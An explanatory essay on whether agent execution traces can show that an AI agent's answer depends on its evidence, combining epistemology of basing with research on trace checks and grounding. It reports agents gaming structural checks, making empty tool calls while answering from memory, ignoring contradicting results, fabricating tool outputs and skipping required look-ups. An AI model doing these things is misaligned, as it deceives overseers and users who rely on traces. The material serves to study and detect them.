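# Can an execution trace show that an agent's conclusion rests on its evidence?

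## What does it mean for a conclusion to rest on evidence, and what does a trace record?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by using tools, for example to search, open files or run code, and then gives an answer. The software around the model usually keeps a log of these steps, called an execution trace. Developers and auditors read traces, or run automatic checks over them, to confirm that an agent gathered evidence before it reached its conclusion. But an agent, like a person, can gather evidence and then ignore it. Philosophers have studied this problem in people since at least the 1970s, and their distinctions also apply to agents.

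John Turri (2010), in *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification*, imagines two jurors, Miss Knowit and Miss Not, at the trial of a Mr Mansour. Both follow the trial closely, so both have good reason to think Mansour guilty, and both correctly conclude that he is. Miss Knowit convicts him because of the evidence, but Miss Not convicts him because he looks suspicious. In the retelling by Gibbs (2019), in *Basing for the Bayesian*, Miss Not hears and understands the evidence, but it does not move her. A transcript of the trial with a note of the two votes would not show that the jurors had different reasons.

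The difference between them is the basing relation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, this relation holds between a reason and a belief when the reason is one for which the person holds the belief. The reason need not be a good one. Miss Not's belief also has a basis, which is Mansour's looks. But something can explain a belief without being a basis for it. *Epistemic Reasons II* contrasts Bobby, who expects to see an old friend again because of a fortune cookie message, with Jessie, who has some groundless beliefs that a brain lesion has just produced. The message is Bobby's reason, though a poor one. The lesion explains Jessie's beliefs, but she has no reason of her own for them.

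Epistemologists use the jurors to distinguish two kinds of justification. A proposition has propositional justification for a person who has good reasons to believe it, whether or not she uses them. A belief has doxastic justification when the person holds it for those good reasons and reasons properly from them. Both jurors have propositional justification for believing that Mansour is guilty, but only Miss Knowit's belief has doxastic justification, which is why Turri grants knowledge to her alone. Most epistemologists think doxastic justification requires basing, although Silva's *Does Doxastic Justification Have a Basing Requirement?* challenges this view.

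### What a trace contains

*When to Intervene?* (2026) defines an LLM agent as a system that uses a large language model to reason and plan, and tools to act towards a goal the user has specified. The model only produces text. A second piece of software, which Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) calls the agent harness, does the rest. Anthropic points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and the harness together.

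To make a tool call, the model writes the name of a tool and its arguments. The harness runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input for the next step. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an industry standard for logging software, gives an example in which the model calls a tool named get_weather with the location Paris. The log contains the call with an identifier, followed by a response with the same identifier and the result "rainy, 57°F".

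Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, a framework for checking traces against written rules, represent one such step as a tuple:

cᵢ = (nᵢ, aᵢ, rᵢ, i)

Here nᵢ is the tool's name, aᵢ the arguments, rᵢ the result and i the step's position in the run. Their trace is the sequence of these tuples. Other definitions are broader. Anthropic's covers the complete record of an attempt at a task, including the model's written reasoning and its outputs, and OpenAI's *Trace grading* describes a trace as the end-to-end log of decisions, tool calls and reasoning steps. The broader sense, which includes the tuples, any written reasoning and the final answer, is more useful for asking what a conclusion rests on. The results rᵢ, or tool outputs, are the agent's evidence.

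The harness logs a tool's name, arguments and result as it executes the call, so a reader can assume that the call happened and returned what the log contains, provided that nobody has altered the log since. The model generates the reasoning and the answer as text. Neither kind of entry records whether one thing depended on another. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works on the subject, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) store the order of events as timestamps and don't treat it as a relation between steps, because an answer that comes after a document need not be based on it. In their scheme, the claim that a step depended on an earlier item is always an inference that needs support beyond reading the log, for instance from replaying the run with the item removed.

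### Two agents, one trace

Suppose a user asks an agent whether version 4.2 of a software package has a known flaw. The agent opens the package file to confirm the version, searches a database of security advisories, reads the advisory it finds, and answers.

| Position | Tool | Arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | read_file | the package file | version 4.2 |
| 2 | search_advisories | the package's name, 4.2 | one matching advisory |
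| 3 | read_advisory | the matching advisory | flaw in 4.2, fixed in 4.3 |
| Final answer | | | "yes, fixed in 4.3" |

Two different agents could have left this trace. The reading agent bases its answer on the evidence, so it would have answered no if the advisory had listed 4.2 as safe. The predetermined agent would have given the same answer whatever the tools returned, perhaps because the advisory was in its model's training text and it is repeating the advisory from memory. Both agents make the same three calls with the same arguments and get the same results. Suppose that any reasoning they write out is also identical. The reading agent is in Miss Knowit's position. The predetermined agent is in Miss Not's, because it has the evidence in front of it but the evidence doesn't influence its verdict.

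This case is harder than the one Elkoussy and Perez use to introduce their framework. They compare two runs of an agent that answers questions about code. In one run the agent searches, reads a file and looks for a string of text before it answers; in the other it gives the same answer without retrieving anything. An evaluator can tell these runs apart from their traces, though not from their answers. A structural check, which tests only the form of a trace, would catch the run with no search, but it passes both the reading agent and the predetermined agent.

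The notation in *When to Intervene?* helps to locate the difference. An agent's next action is a draw from a probability distribution π(· | g, τ), where g is the goal and τ the trace so far. Both agents fit this description, since the advisory is part of τ for each of them. But a function can have an argument that makes no difference to its value. Take any other trace τ′ that has the same calls and different results. For the predetermined agent,

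π("yes, fixed in 4.3" | g, τ) = π("yes, fixed in 4.3" | g, τ′)

however the results in τ′ bear on the question. For the reading agent the two probabilities come apart when the advisory in τ′ gives different information about version 4.2. The reading agent's answer therefore has evidential dependence: it is what it is because of the content of the evidence, and relevantly different evidence would, other things equal, have led to a different answer. The trace in the table contains τ and one answer. It contains no τ′.

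### Why it matters when both answers are right

On the day of the run, a user has no reason to prefer either agent. The maintainers then discover that the fix in 4.3 was incomplete and amend the advisory to name 4.4 as the first safe version. When the user asks again, the reading agent answers "yes, fixed in 4.4". The predetermined agent also opens the amended advisory but still answers "yes, fixed in 4.3", so a user who trusts it installs a version that still has the flaw.

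Such changes are routine. Anthropic says research agents are hard to evaluate partly because the right answers shift as the reference material changes. Elkoussy and Perez write that answering from memory "fails silently when memory and environment diverge", and one of their experiments suggests how much accuracy can depend on it. They asked three models to locate public functions and classes in 16 Python code repositories, 160 questions in all, and gave them tools for listing directories and reading files. Under the default prompt, the share of correct answers fell from 52.0 percent to 24.0 percent as the repositories became less popular. One would expect such a drop if the models were partly recalling well-known code instead of looking it up. But Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge that popular repositories also differ from obscure ones in size and complexity, so the drop does not isolate the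 effect of recall.

The same worry applies to the jurors. Miss Not was right about Mansour, but at the next trial she would convict an innocent defendant who looked suspicious. *Believing For a Reason* (Turri 2011) gives a starker case, in which a juror has impeccable evidence but lets a coin toss decide whether the defendant is guilty. Turri holds that believing for a good reason is more valuable than merely having one. For anyone who relies on an agent repeatedly, part of that value is practical. A correct answer from the reading agent is some reason to trust its next answer, on a package nobody has asked about before, but one from the predetermined agent is a much weaker reason, because the facts only happened to match the answer it would have given anyway.

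An answer can rest on evidence and still be false. If someone enters a false advisory in the database, the reading agent will repeat the error, while the predetermined agent may happen to be right because its information is older. An answer can also rest on evidence through bad reasoning, which is the main point of Turri's 2010 paper. Another of Turri's jurors, Miss Improper, concludes that Mansour is guilty from his motive, his earlier threats, the eyewitnesses and the fingerprints, but she takes these facts to indicate guilt only because of a tea-leaf reading. Turri's Mr Lacy knows that the Spurs will win if they play the Pistons, and that they will play the Pistons. He infers from this that the Spurs will win, but he uses a rule that permits any conclusion from any two premises. Both base their beliefs on good reasons, but neither belief is doxastically justified.

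An agent can make the same kind of mistake as Mr Lacy. Suppose it compares version numbers as plain text, character by character, to decide whether 4.2 is older than the repaired version. This gives the right result if the repair came in 4.3, but the wrong one if it came in 4.10, because "4.2" sorts after "4.10". The agent's answer still rests on the advisory, so showing that it does would not establish whether the agent used the advisory well.

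### Conclusions and beliefs

Philosophers define basing as a relation between reasons and beliefs, and whether language models have beliefs is disputed. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a model continues text without forming beliefs or adjudicating evidence. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) examine an argument for doubt that applies even if a model's internal states represent the world. A belief is defective if it is false, but the internal states of a model trained only to predict text are correct to the extent that they help it predict, and a false representation could help perfectly well. Hofweber and colleagues think the argument works for such models but not for all. When developers train a model further on human ratings that reward truthfulness, its states can acquire truth as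 a standard and so become beliefs.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked each model for 16 different judgments or decisions about each of 500 cases in three domains (screening for kidney disease, the deduction game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments), with 500 cases per domain. They then tested whether a single number per case, which they interpret as a degree of belief, could predict responses they had held back. The predictions ranked the responses correctly in roughly 80 to 95 percent of comparisons for highly capable models, but were much less accurate for weaker ones. Smolin and Wilder conclude that "belief" is a useful abstraction for predicting what capable models do, but leave open whether there is more to having a belief.

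We can ask what an agent's answer rests on without settling this dispute. The answer is a conclusion in the ordinary sense that the run ends with it and people act on it. Whether the advisory's content affected the answer is a question about how the system works, and it means the same thing whether or not a belief lies behind the answer. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) takes this approach. It applies the basing relation to model outputs by functional criteria and argues that the results are informative whether the vocabulary fits "genuinely" or merely "as-if". For an agent, then, basing is the relation between its conclusion and the reasons for which it actually reaches that conclusion, as opposed to reasons that only appear in its trace.

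Philosophers disagree about what this relation is, and three accounts are relevant to traces. On a causal account, a belief rests on a reason when the reason causes or sustains the belief in an appropriate way. On a counterfactual account, such as the one Marshall Swain developed around 1980, a belief rests on a reason if the reason would have caused it in suitable circumstances, even if something else actually did. *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) summarises a third account, the doxastic one, on which a belief rests on a reason when the reason seems to the person to be a good reason for the belief.

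## What do structural checks on a trace test?

The causal, counterfactual and doxastic accounts all concern why an agent reaches its conclusion. The checks that developers now run on traces address simpler questions, which a program can usually answer by comparing log entries. The weakest check establishes only that a certain tool call occurred. Stricter checks test when the call occurred, what its arguments were, whether the names in the answer appear in a tool output, and whether each claim is linked to a recorded item.

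### Required calls, in the right order

*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes checks that engineers at BMW and Amazon Web Services wrote for an agent that assists drivers. In one test, a customer asks the agent to record a new phone number. The test passes only if the trace contains calls to both the tool that looks up the customer and the tool that updates the customer's data. The engineers can repeat the test in German or Chinese by translating the customer's message, because the test doesn't check the wording of the agent's reply. In the running example, such a check would require a call to read_advisory, which both the reading agent and the predetermined agent make.

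A call made after the answer cannot have informed it, so many checks also test order. Kohl and colleagues describe another agent, which diagnoses faults in cloud services. Their test requires it to consult a description of the system's architecture before opening the error logs. Several services produce similar error messages, so an agent that doesn't know which services are in use can easily form a wrong hypothesis.

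Order matters even more when an agent changes something. Company rules may require an agent to look up a record before changing it, but the agent can skip the look-up and still make the right change. *PolicyGuide* (2026) counts these "near misses" on simulated retail tasks, looking only at runs that ended with the correct outcome and so would pass an evaluation of outcomes alone. With the paper's own system for steering agents through a company's policy, 59 of 170 changes (34.7 percent) lacked at least one required look-up. With a competing system, PolicyGuard, 80 of 169 changes (47.3 percent) did.

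A program can also run this kind of check before a change takes place. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) puts "gates" between an agent and the database of a simulated airline. When the agent proposes a call that would alter a booking, a gate reads the database and checks the call against a written rule, such as one requiring the agent to read a record before writing to it. The gate then allows the call or rejects it with a reason, without using a language model to decide. The gates prevented a meaningful share of the failures in which the agent silently left the database in the wrong state, and the improvement recurred in a separate set of trials.

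### Arguments that match the case

An agent can make the right calls in the right order but with the wrong arguments. It might search for version 4.1 of the package, or open an advisory on another package. Checking the arguments catches both mistakes. Kohl and colleagues' phone-number test, for instance, also requires the update to contain the right customer identifier and the exact new number.

In the running example, a rule could require read_advisory to receive an identifier that search_advisories had returned. This rule comes closer to testing evidential dependence than the others so far. Advisory identifiers are hard to guess, so an agent that supplies the right one probably took it from the search result. But passing this check only supports the claim that the call depended on the search result. The predetermined agent also needs that result to find the advisory, although its final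 answer doesn't depend on what the advisory says.

### Rules over a whole trace

*AgentLTL*, the framework in which Elkoussy and Perez represent a trace as a sequence of tuples, can express all of these checks in one language. It builds on linear temporal logic, which computer scientists have used since the 1970s to state what must happen in a sequence of events, and when. The formula G φ is true at a point in the trace if φ is true there and at every later point. F φ is true if φ is true there or at some later point. So the rule

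G(search_advisories → F read_advisory)

requires every search to lead, sooner or later, to the reading of an advisory. Elkoussy and Perez add predicates about tool calls. Before(t₁, t₂), for example, is true if the first call to t₁ precedes the first call to t₂, and false if either call is missing. They also add the quantifiers "for every" and "for some", which range over values found in the trace, so that a rule can require the agent to process every number that a tool returned.

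A procedure is a set of such rules, each with a weight wᵢ. If V is the set of rules that a trace τ breaks, its compliance score is

C(τ) = 1 − (sum of wᵢ over the rules in V) / (sum of wᵢ over all rules)

which lies between 0 and 1. The logic does not determine the weights. In their own experiments Elkoussy and Perez give 4 to the overall order of calls, 3 to the order of particular pairs, 3 to the number of calls, 2 to the choice between branches, 1.5 to arguments that come from the user's request, and 1 to exact arguments, including those that come from earlier outputs. The table applies these weights to two faulty runs of the running example. In one, the agent answers straight after the search. In the other, it opens an advisory on the wrong package.

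| Rule | Weight | No advisory opened | Wrong advisory opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search uses the package name from the question | 1.5 | kept | kept |
| The three tools run in the prescribed order | 4 | broken | kept |
| The search comes before the reading of an advisory | 3 | broken | kept |
| The agent reads exactly one advisory | 3 | broken | kept |
| The advisory is the one that the search returned | 1 | broken | broken |
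| Compliance score | | 1 − 11/12.5 = 0.12 | 1 − 1/12.5 = 0.92 |

One run scores 0.12 and the other 0.92, although neither agent has seen the relevant advisory. Elkoussy and Perez chose a low weight for exact arguments because one arithmetic error early in a run would otherwise sharply lower the whole score. Testing whether an answer has the right evidence behind it would require different weights. But no weights would separate the reading agent from the predetermined agent, because both follow all five rules and score 1.

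A program can use the same rules to score a completed trace (offline) or to block calls during a run (online). Online, it adds each proposed call to the trace so far and blocks the call if it would break a rule in a way that no later call could fix. It can enforce the rule that the agent must read the advisory before it answers, because an agent that answers first has already broken the rule. It can't enforce the rule that every search must eventually lead to a reading, because the agent could still comply until the run ends.

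Elkoussy and Perez tested both uses on seven models and twelve kinds of multi-step procedure, such as loops and branches. The tools had neutral names like tool_a and performed simple arithmetic. In one setting, the harness blocked an offending call and warned the model, but let the call through if the model immediately repeated it unchanged. This raised compliance in five of the seven models. It raised the share of correct answers by only 1.9 percentage points on average, and the effect varied widely between models. Gemma-4-31B went from 50.8 to 91.1 percent correct, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 94.4 to 71.1 percent even though its compliance improved. A harsher setting, which ended the run after repeated violations, reduced the share of correct answers for all seven models.

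Failing a structural check does not prove that an agent ignored its evidence. Without any intervention, DeepSeek-V4-Pro satisfied only 15.3 percent of the checks on overall order, yet 94.4 percent of its answers were correct. A model has little chance of guessing the numbers these tools return, so most of DeepSeek's answers must have depended on the outputs even though it made the calls in the wrong order. Elkoussy and Perez suggest that models break ordering rules partly because they send several calls at once when the procedure requires them one at a time.

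The score can also serve as a reward in training. Elkoussy and Perez trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on 300 examples with the reward

R = 0.5 C + 0.25 A + 0.25 e^(−d)

where A is 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong one in the right format and 0 otherwise, and d measures how many edits separate the model's trace from a reference trace. On the full benchmark, correct answers rose from 13.4 to 57.2 percent and compliance from 0.562 to 0.775, while the average number of tool calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1. The gains extended to procedures and tool names that the model had not met in training. The other two terms matter, because a model rewarded for compliance alone could learn to produce nearly empty traces, and rewards for the form of a trace can also teach an agent to make empty tool calls.

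Some rules require the agent to state what a call is for. For example, a coding agent's harness can refuse to run any shell command unless the model has declared a reason for it and a type from a short list, which might include collecting information, changing something, testing a hypothesis and verifying finished work. The command alone does not determine the type, since running a test suite is a hypothesis test if the agent doubts the outcome and a verification if it is only confirming finished work. The harness can reject commands that contradict their declared type, such as one that deletes files but is labeled as collecting information. For a hypothesis test, it can require the reason to name the belief being tested and the observation that would refute it. An auditor can then see a purpose for every command, written before the command ran. But a model can write a plausible reason for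 almost any command. The reading agent and the predetermined agent could both declare that they are searching "to find out whether 4.2 has a known flaw", and the harness would run both searches.

### Names that appear in a tool output

The checks so far concern the calls. A grounding check concerns the answer itself. Elkoussy and Perez define it as

for every e in ent(a), e is in out(τ)

where ent(a) is the set of names, file paths and numbers in the answer a, and out(τ) is the set of those that appeared in tool outputs. In the running example the answer contains "4.3", which also appears in the advisory, so both agents pass.

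The check can still catch the predetermined agent after the maintainers amend the advisory to name 4.4, but only if the new text no longer mentions 4.3. The agent's old answer then fails because 4.3 appears in no tool output. If the new text still mentions 4.3, for example to explain that the fix in that version was incomplete, the wrong answer passes.

Elkoussy and Perez tried the check on the 160 questions about Python code described earlier. Each of the three models answered every question twice under each of two prompts, which gave 1,917 valid traces. The default prompt told the models to read the code and not to rely on memory. The strict prompt told them to mention only what they had read in an opened file, and to say "I don't know" if they could not find the answer there. The table gives the percentage of runs in each category.

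| Model | Prompt | Correct, grounded | Incorrect, grounded | Correct, ungrounded | Incorrect, ungrounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | default | 3.4 | 48.4 | 7.5 | 40.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | strict | 4.1 | 50.6 | 3.8 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | default | 0.0 | 0.0 | 49.7 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | strict | 0.3 | 3.4 | 59.4 | 36.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | default | 0.0 | 1.6 | 48.8 | 49.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | strict | 3.4 | 9.7 | 44.7 | 42.2 |

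Answers that were both correct and grounded never exceeded 4.1 percent. Averaged over the six rows, about nine in ten grounded answers were incorrect, compared with a little over half of the ungrounded ones. Most of the grounded answers came from the smallest model, which often opened a file and then named it as the location when the function was elsewhere. Such an answer passes the check because the file's path appears in the trace.

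Elkoussy and Perez interpret the many correct but ungrounded answers from the larger models as a sign that these models recalled the code from training. That is plausible, but answers can also be classed as ungrounded for other reasons. The check counts only the contents of files the agent opened, and many runs answered from directory listings alone. If a model sees a file called api.py in a listing and infers that it contains the function, it has used evidence from a tool, but its answer is still classed as ungrounded. A long answer can also fail when most of the names in it are grounded. In one run, 53 of the 76 names in the answer had appeared in files the agent had read, but the answer failed because the other 23 had not.

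The case for recall also relies on the drop in correct answers on less popular repositories, but a table in the paper's appendix shows the opposite, with the higher share, 52.0 percent, in the least popular group. The table's labels are probably reversed, because that group contains 300 runs, which is exactly what the five most popular repositories would produce with ten questions each, three models and two runs per question.

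An answer with no names in it, such as a refusal, passes the check automatically because there is nothing to look up. Under the strict prompt, refusals made up 16.0 percent of the grounded answers from Qwen3.5-9B, 71.4 percent of those from Gemma-4-31B and 91.7 percent of those from Qwen3.5-397B. With that prompt, Qwen3.5-397B also opened about seven more files per run, and its share of correct answers rose by ten points, but hardly any of its correct answers passed the check. In the running example, a bare "no" would also pass, whatever the advisory stated.

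Elkoussy and Perez also gave each trace to another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and asked it whether the trace supported every factual claim in the answer. This judge accepted 6.4 percent of the answers as grounded, while the check accepted 20.9 percent. The two methods agreed on 77.6 percent of traces, which, given their separate rates, means that both accepted about 2.5 percent of the answers and the judge alone accepted about 4 percent. This contradicts Elkoussy and Perez's conclusion that passing the check is necessary but not sufficient for the judge to accept an answer. The judge probably accepted answers that the check rejected because its instructions allowed support from any tool result, including directory listings.

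The grounding check has gaps, but it takes very little compute and is fast enough to stop an answer before the user sees it. It gives the same result every time and lists the exact names it could not find, while the judge needed five model calls per trace and returned only yes or no. If an agent invents a file path or version number that no tool returned, a simple string comparison is enough to catch it.

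### Facts linked to their sources

A name in the answer can appear in the trace but refer to something else there. Suppose the agent opens an advisory for the wrong package, and it happens to report a flaw in version 4.2 and a fix in version 4.3. The answer "yes, fixed in 4.3" would pass the grounding check, even though the agent has learned nothing about the package it was asked about.

Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, address this with what they call an Evidence Ledger. For each fact the agent obtains, the ledger records which interaction produced it and which entity it describes. Their example is an agent that has to refund a customer for a duplicate charge, C2. If the agent looks up another charge, C1, and finds the amount $49.99, it has not established the amount of C2, even if C2 is also $49.99. For an action a with a set of required facts R(a), the rule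 is

Supported(a) if and only if every r in R(a) is established before a.

A deterministic program applies the rule to the trace, without a model as judge. Facts can also come from the agent's own actions. For example, if the refund returns the number R42, a later message to the customer must use R42, not a number from another refund.

Lin and colleagues built 656 test cases around this rule, in areas such as customer service, finance and healthcare, and ran five models on them, each in two harnesses. The rate of success in all respects ranged from 37.7 percent of cases for GLM-5.2 in the ZCode harness to 67.2 percent for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code. On cases that called for a single action, agents often acted before completing the required investigation. This happened in 37.0 to 66.9 percent of the runs in which they acted at all. On cases that called for an investigation but no action,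 agents stopped before finishing the investigation in 21.7 to 62.9 percent of runs.

Tests of judgement alone would have missed most of this. On 100 of the single-action cases, Lin and colleagues gave three of the model and harness combinations all the evidence and a proposed action, and asked whether the action was permissible. The combinations answered correctly in 95 to 99 percent of cases. When they had to gather the evidence and carry out the action themselves, they succeeded in 28 to 52 percent. The interactive task was harder in several ways, so the gap does not isolate the effect of having to gather evidence, but the traces show that skipped investigation was a frequent problem.

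When an agent completed the investigation before acting, it succeeded in at least 93.2 percent of runs in nine of the ten combinations. This does not establish that agents use the evidence well once they have it, because every single-action case calls for an action. An agent that was determined to act whatever it found would also do well, provided that it made the required look-ups and copied the right details into its call. Comparing these cases with ones that call for no action would expose such an agent, but the ledger for one successful refund would look the same whether or not the agent relied on the evidence. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this limit and describe their subject as "observable support rather than internal reliance".

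Within that limit, the ledger appears to be accurate. Human reviewers examined 300 actions from the agents' runs and disagreed with the program on 3 of the 150 it had classed as supported and 2 of the 150 it had classed as unsupported. The program also rejected all 50 test traces in which Lin and colleagues had replaced good evidence with evidence that was out of date or about the wrong entity. It needed one fix, after an error in how it handled dates led it to reject four valid runs. The main drawback is that people have to write down in advance which facts each action requires.

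### A recorded flow of content and established support

In their survey, Wang and colleagues represent a run as a graph and distinguish two kinds of link between a claim and an item in the trace. A *candidate link* indicates that the item could have contributed content to the claim, while *support* means that the item's content warrants the claim.

A program can compute candidate links from the log. In the running example, the log records that read_advisory returned the advisory, the harness passed it to the model's final step, and that step produced the answer. Content could therefore have travelled along this path from the advisory to the answer. If nobody has yet judged whether the advisory supports the answer, the program adds a candidate link. It would add this link for both the reading agent and the predetermined agent.

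To establish support, a human or a model has to read the advisory and the answer and decide whether the advisory makes the answer credible enough by a standard the evaluators set beforehand. Unlike a structural check, this judgment considers what the evidence means. An advisory that mentions 4.3 only to report that its fix had failed would pass a grounding check, but it would not support the answer "yes, fixed in 4.3".

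Wang and colleagues also define support independently of the agent, so a passage supports a claim whether or not any agent has ever retrieved it. The original advisory therefore supports both agents' answer equally, just as the evidence at the trial supported Miss Not's verdict. Such support corresponds to having a good reason, or propositional justification, and does not show whether the agent reached its conclusion for that reason.

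Wang and colleagues treat a citation as the agent's declaration that the source supports the claim, and they count an error if it does not. A program that tests only whether each citation leads to an item in the trace will catch invented sources but miss real ones that do not support the claim.

A tool output can also influence an agent's decision without supporting it, and a false entry in an agent's memory can prompt an action. Wang and colleagues therefore record dependence as a separate relation, which the log alone cannot establish. For developers whose agents will be audited, they conclude that recording every token would add little, because a more detailed log still would not show support or dependence. They recommend spending the money on the ability to replay runs and on an agreed procedure for judging support.

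## How can an agent pass the checks without using what it found?

Structural checks test calls, arguments, names and links, and an agent can get all of these right even if no tool output affects its answer. This can happen in four ways. A rule may pass because nothing in the run falls under it. The agent may answer from memory and run a search anyway. It may settle on an answer early and use the remaining steps only to confirm it. Or it may read the evidence and ignore it.

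### Rules with nothing to apply to

Suppose a rule requires the agent to read every advisory its search returns. The agent misspells the package's name, the search returns an empty list, and the agent answers "yes, fixed in 4.3" from memory. The run passes because there were no advisories to read.

Engineers who verify hardware and software call this vacuous satisfaction. They use programs called model checkers to test whether a system obeys a rule in temporal logic, such as

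G(request → F acknowledgment)

which requires an acknowledgment to follow every request. A system that never receives a request obeys this rule, because in logic an "if ... then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. According to *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010), Beatty and Bryant described the problem in 1994 as "antecedent failure". The paper also gives a more general definition, on which a rule holds vacuously if some part of it is irrelevant to whether the system satisfies it. One can test a part by replacing it with other formulas. In a system without requests, the rule above still holds if "acknowledgment" becomes "shutdown" or anything else.

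*Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) applies the idea to single traces. For each "if" condition in a rule, it generates a second formula which asserts that the condition never occurs. For the rule that every search must lead to the reading of an advisory, this formula is

G(¬search_advisories)

where ¬ means "not". A trace that satisfies this formula contains no search, so it passes the original rule vacuously. For the misspelled package name, the equivalent test is whether the list of advisories was empty.

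Checks on agents can also pass when the item they should examine is missing. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, tested the "gates" in their own published catalogue, which decide whether an agent has finished a task. They found 47 with this flaw, all in code that had passed review. One gate was meant to catch invented legal citations, but it used the same reference list to recognise citations and to check them. If an agent invented a case from a law report series that was not on the list, the gate did not recognise the citation and so never checked it.

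Ben-David, Copty and colleagues note in *Vacuity in practice* that people who verify systems do not regard every vacuous pass as a problem. If a package has no advisories, an empty list is the correct search result, and the answer "no known flaw" can rest on it. A test for vacuity can therefore identify runs that deserve a closer look, but it can't show whether the agent used its evidence.

A vacuous rule has a part that one can replace without changing whether the rule holds, just as one can replace the advisory without changing the predetermined agent's answer. A program can test replacements in the rule using only the rule and the trace, but testing a replacement advisory requires running the agent again.

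### Answers that the evidence does not reach

An agent can also pass when the rules do apply. The predetermined agent may have its answer from training before it makes a tool call, and search only because its instructions require it. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) describes an agent that had to name the star of the sitcom *Roseanne* who appears in the film *Scream 2*. The agent had the answer, Laurie Metcalf, immediately, but a critic model intervened and triggered a search. After more interventions, the agent used up its 18 steps without answering. If the critic had stopped after one search, the trace would probably have contained a question, a relevant search and a correct answer, in the right order.

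Sometimes the agent makes up its mind during the run. Suppose the search lists the advisory under the title "Flaw in 4.2, fixed in 4.3", and the agent decides on its answer from the title. It then opens the advisory because a rule requires it to, but it would give the same answer even if the last paragraph named 4.4 as the first safe version. Its answer rests on evidence, the title, but not on the advisory, which the check was meant to make the agent take into account.

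An agent can even notice that the evidence contradicts its answer and give the answer anyway. In the running example, it might write that the amended advisory names 4.4, remark that advisories sometimes contain errors, and answer "yes, fixed in 4.3". *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) describes a run like this, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify a molecule from its spectra. The agent proposed an isopropyl ester and simulated its spectrum. One signal in the simulation came from six hydrogen atoms, but the corresponding signal in the measured spectrum came from three. The agent wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", but soon afterwards it attributed the mismatch to errors in the simulation and submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer. The number of hydrogen atoms follows from the structure itself, so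 simulation error was a poor explanation. The failure is visible here because the agent wrote down its reasoning. Without that, the trace would show only a relevant test and then an answer.

### Tool results that contradict memory

When the advisory agrees with the agent's memory, the answer doesn't show which one the agent used. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) separates the two by having tools return values that differ from what a model would plausibly remember. The benchmark has 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. The model needs a tool for 750 of them and should answer the other 250 directly. It first decides whether to call a tool, then receives the planted value, and then writes its answer without further calls. A rule-based program and two language models each label the run, and the majority label counts.

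The best of 19 models, Grok-4.3, called the tool and used the result properly in 86.33 percent of the tasks that needed a tool. The share of these tasks in which a model called the tool but ignored the result ranged from 0.67 percent for two Qwen models to 30.43 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, and was below 6 percent for 17 of the 19 models. Every model except Llama-3.1-8B failed more often by making no valid call than by ignoring the result, and a structural check would catch a missing call. It would also catch two models outside the main ranking that made no valid calls, although some of their answers named a tool and gave plausible values. For one of them, a fault in the software that reads the model's calls may have contributed to the lack of valid calls.

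Most of these models rarely ignored a result when it was the only one and came immediately before the answer. The rate also varied by subject. Using only the rule-based labels and excluding two Llama models that called tools almost indiscriminately, the median model ignored the result in 12.24 percent of finance tasks and 0.68 percent of cybersecurity tasks. Soni suggests that remembered share prices and market values compete with the ones the tool returns, but warns that the choice of planted values could also affect the comparison.

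The benchmark can show that an answer did not follow the tool's output, but not why. The model may have used its own value from the start, or it may have read the planted value and rejected it as implausible. Soni does not claim to identify where the competing value came from.

### Why training can reward empty calls

Developers often train research agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, and an algorithm makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, give the usual reward as

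R = λ R_format + (1 − λ) R_answer

where R_format measures whether the agent's calls and other output have the required form, R_answer measures whether its final answer is correct, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets their relative weight. Neither term depends on how the agent reached its answer, so the reading agent and the predetermined agent earn the same reward in the running example. The reward favours reading only on questions that the model would otherwise get wrong. If the training questions are mostly about well-known facts, there may be few of these.

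Similar scoring can also hide dishonesty. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) points out that common benchmarks score an agent's calls and its final answer. These benchmarks therefore give the same score to an agent that invents a tool's result and one that reports that the tool failed, if both end with an incorrect answer. A training reward based on these scores would give the agent no reason to prefer the truthful report.

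Ma and colleagues call the resulting behaviour tool-call hacking. They define it as earning high training rewards through well-formed calls and correct answers when the agent's reasoning and actions do not "causally depend on the content returned by the tools". They describe two symptoms: the agent falls back on a narrow range of tools, and its reasoning or answers stay the same when the tool outputs change meaningfully. They limit the definition to tools that retrieve information, because the output of a calculator or a program usually goes straight into the answer, where errors are easier to see.

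DeepResearcher, an agent trained with only format and answer rewards, used a narrow range of tools. After it was retrained with a larger set of tools, 94.6 percent of its calls went to web search and only 3.2 percent to the browser, which opens the pages a search finds. The agent apparently read little beyond the short extracts in the search results. But those extracts are evidence too, so its preference for searching does not establish that it ignored what it found.

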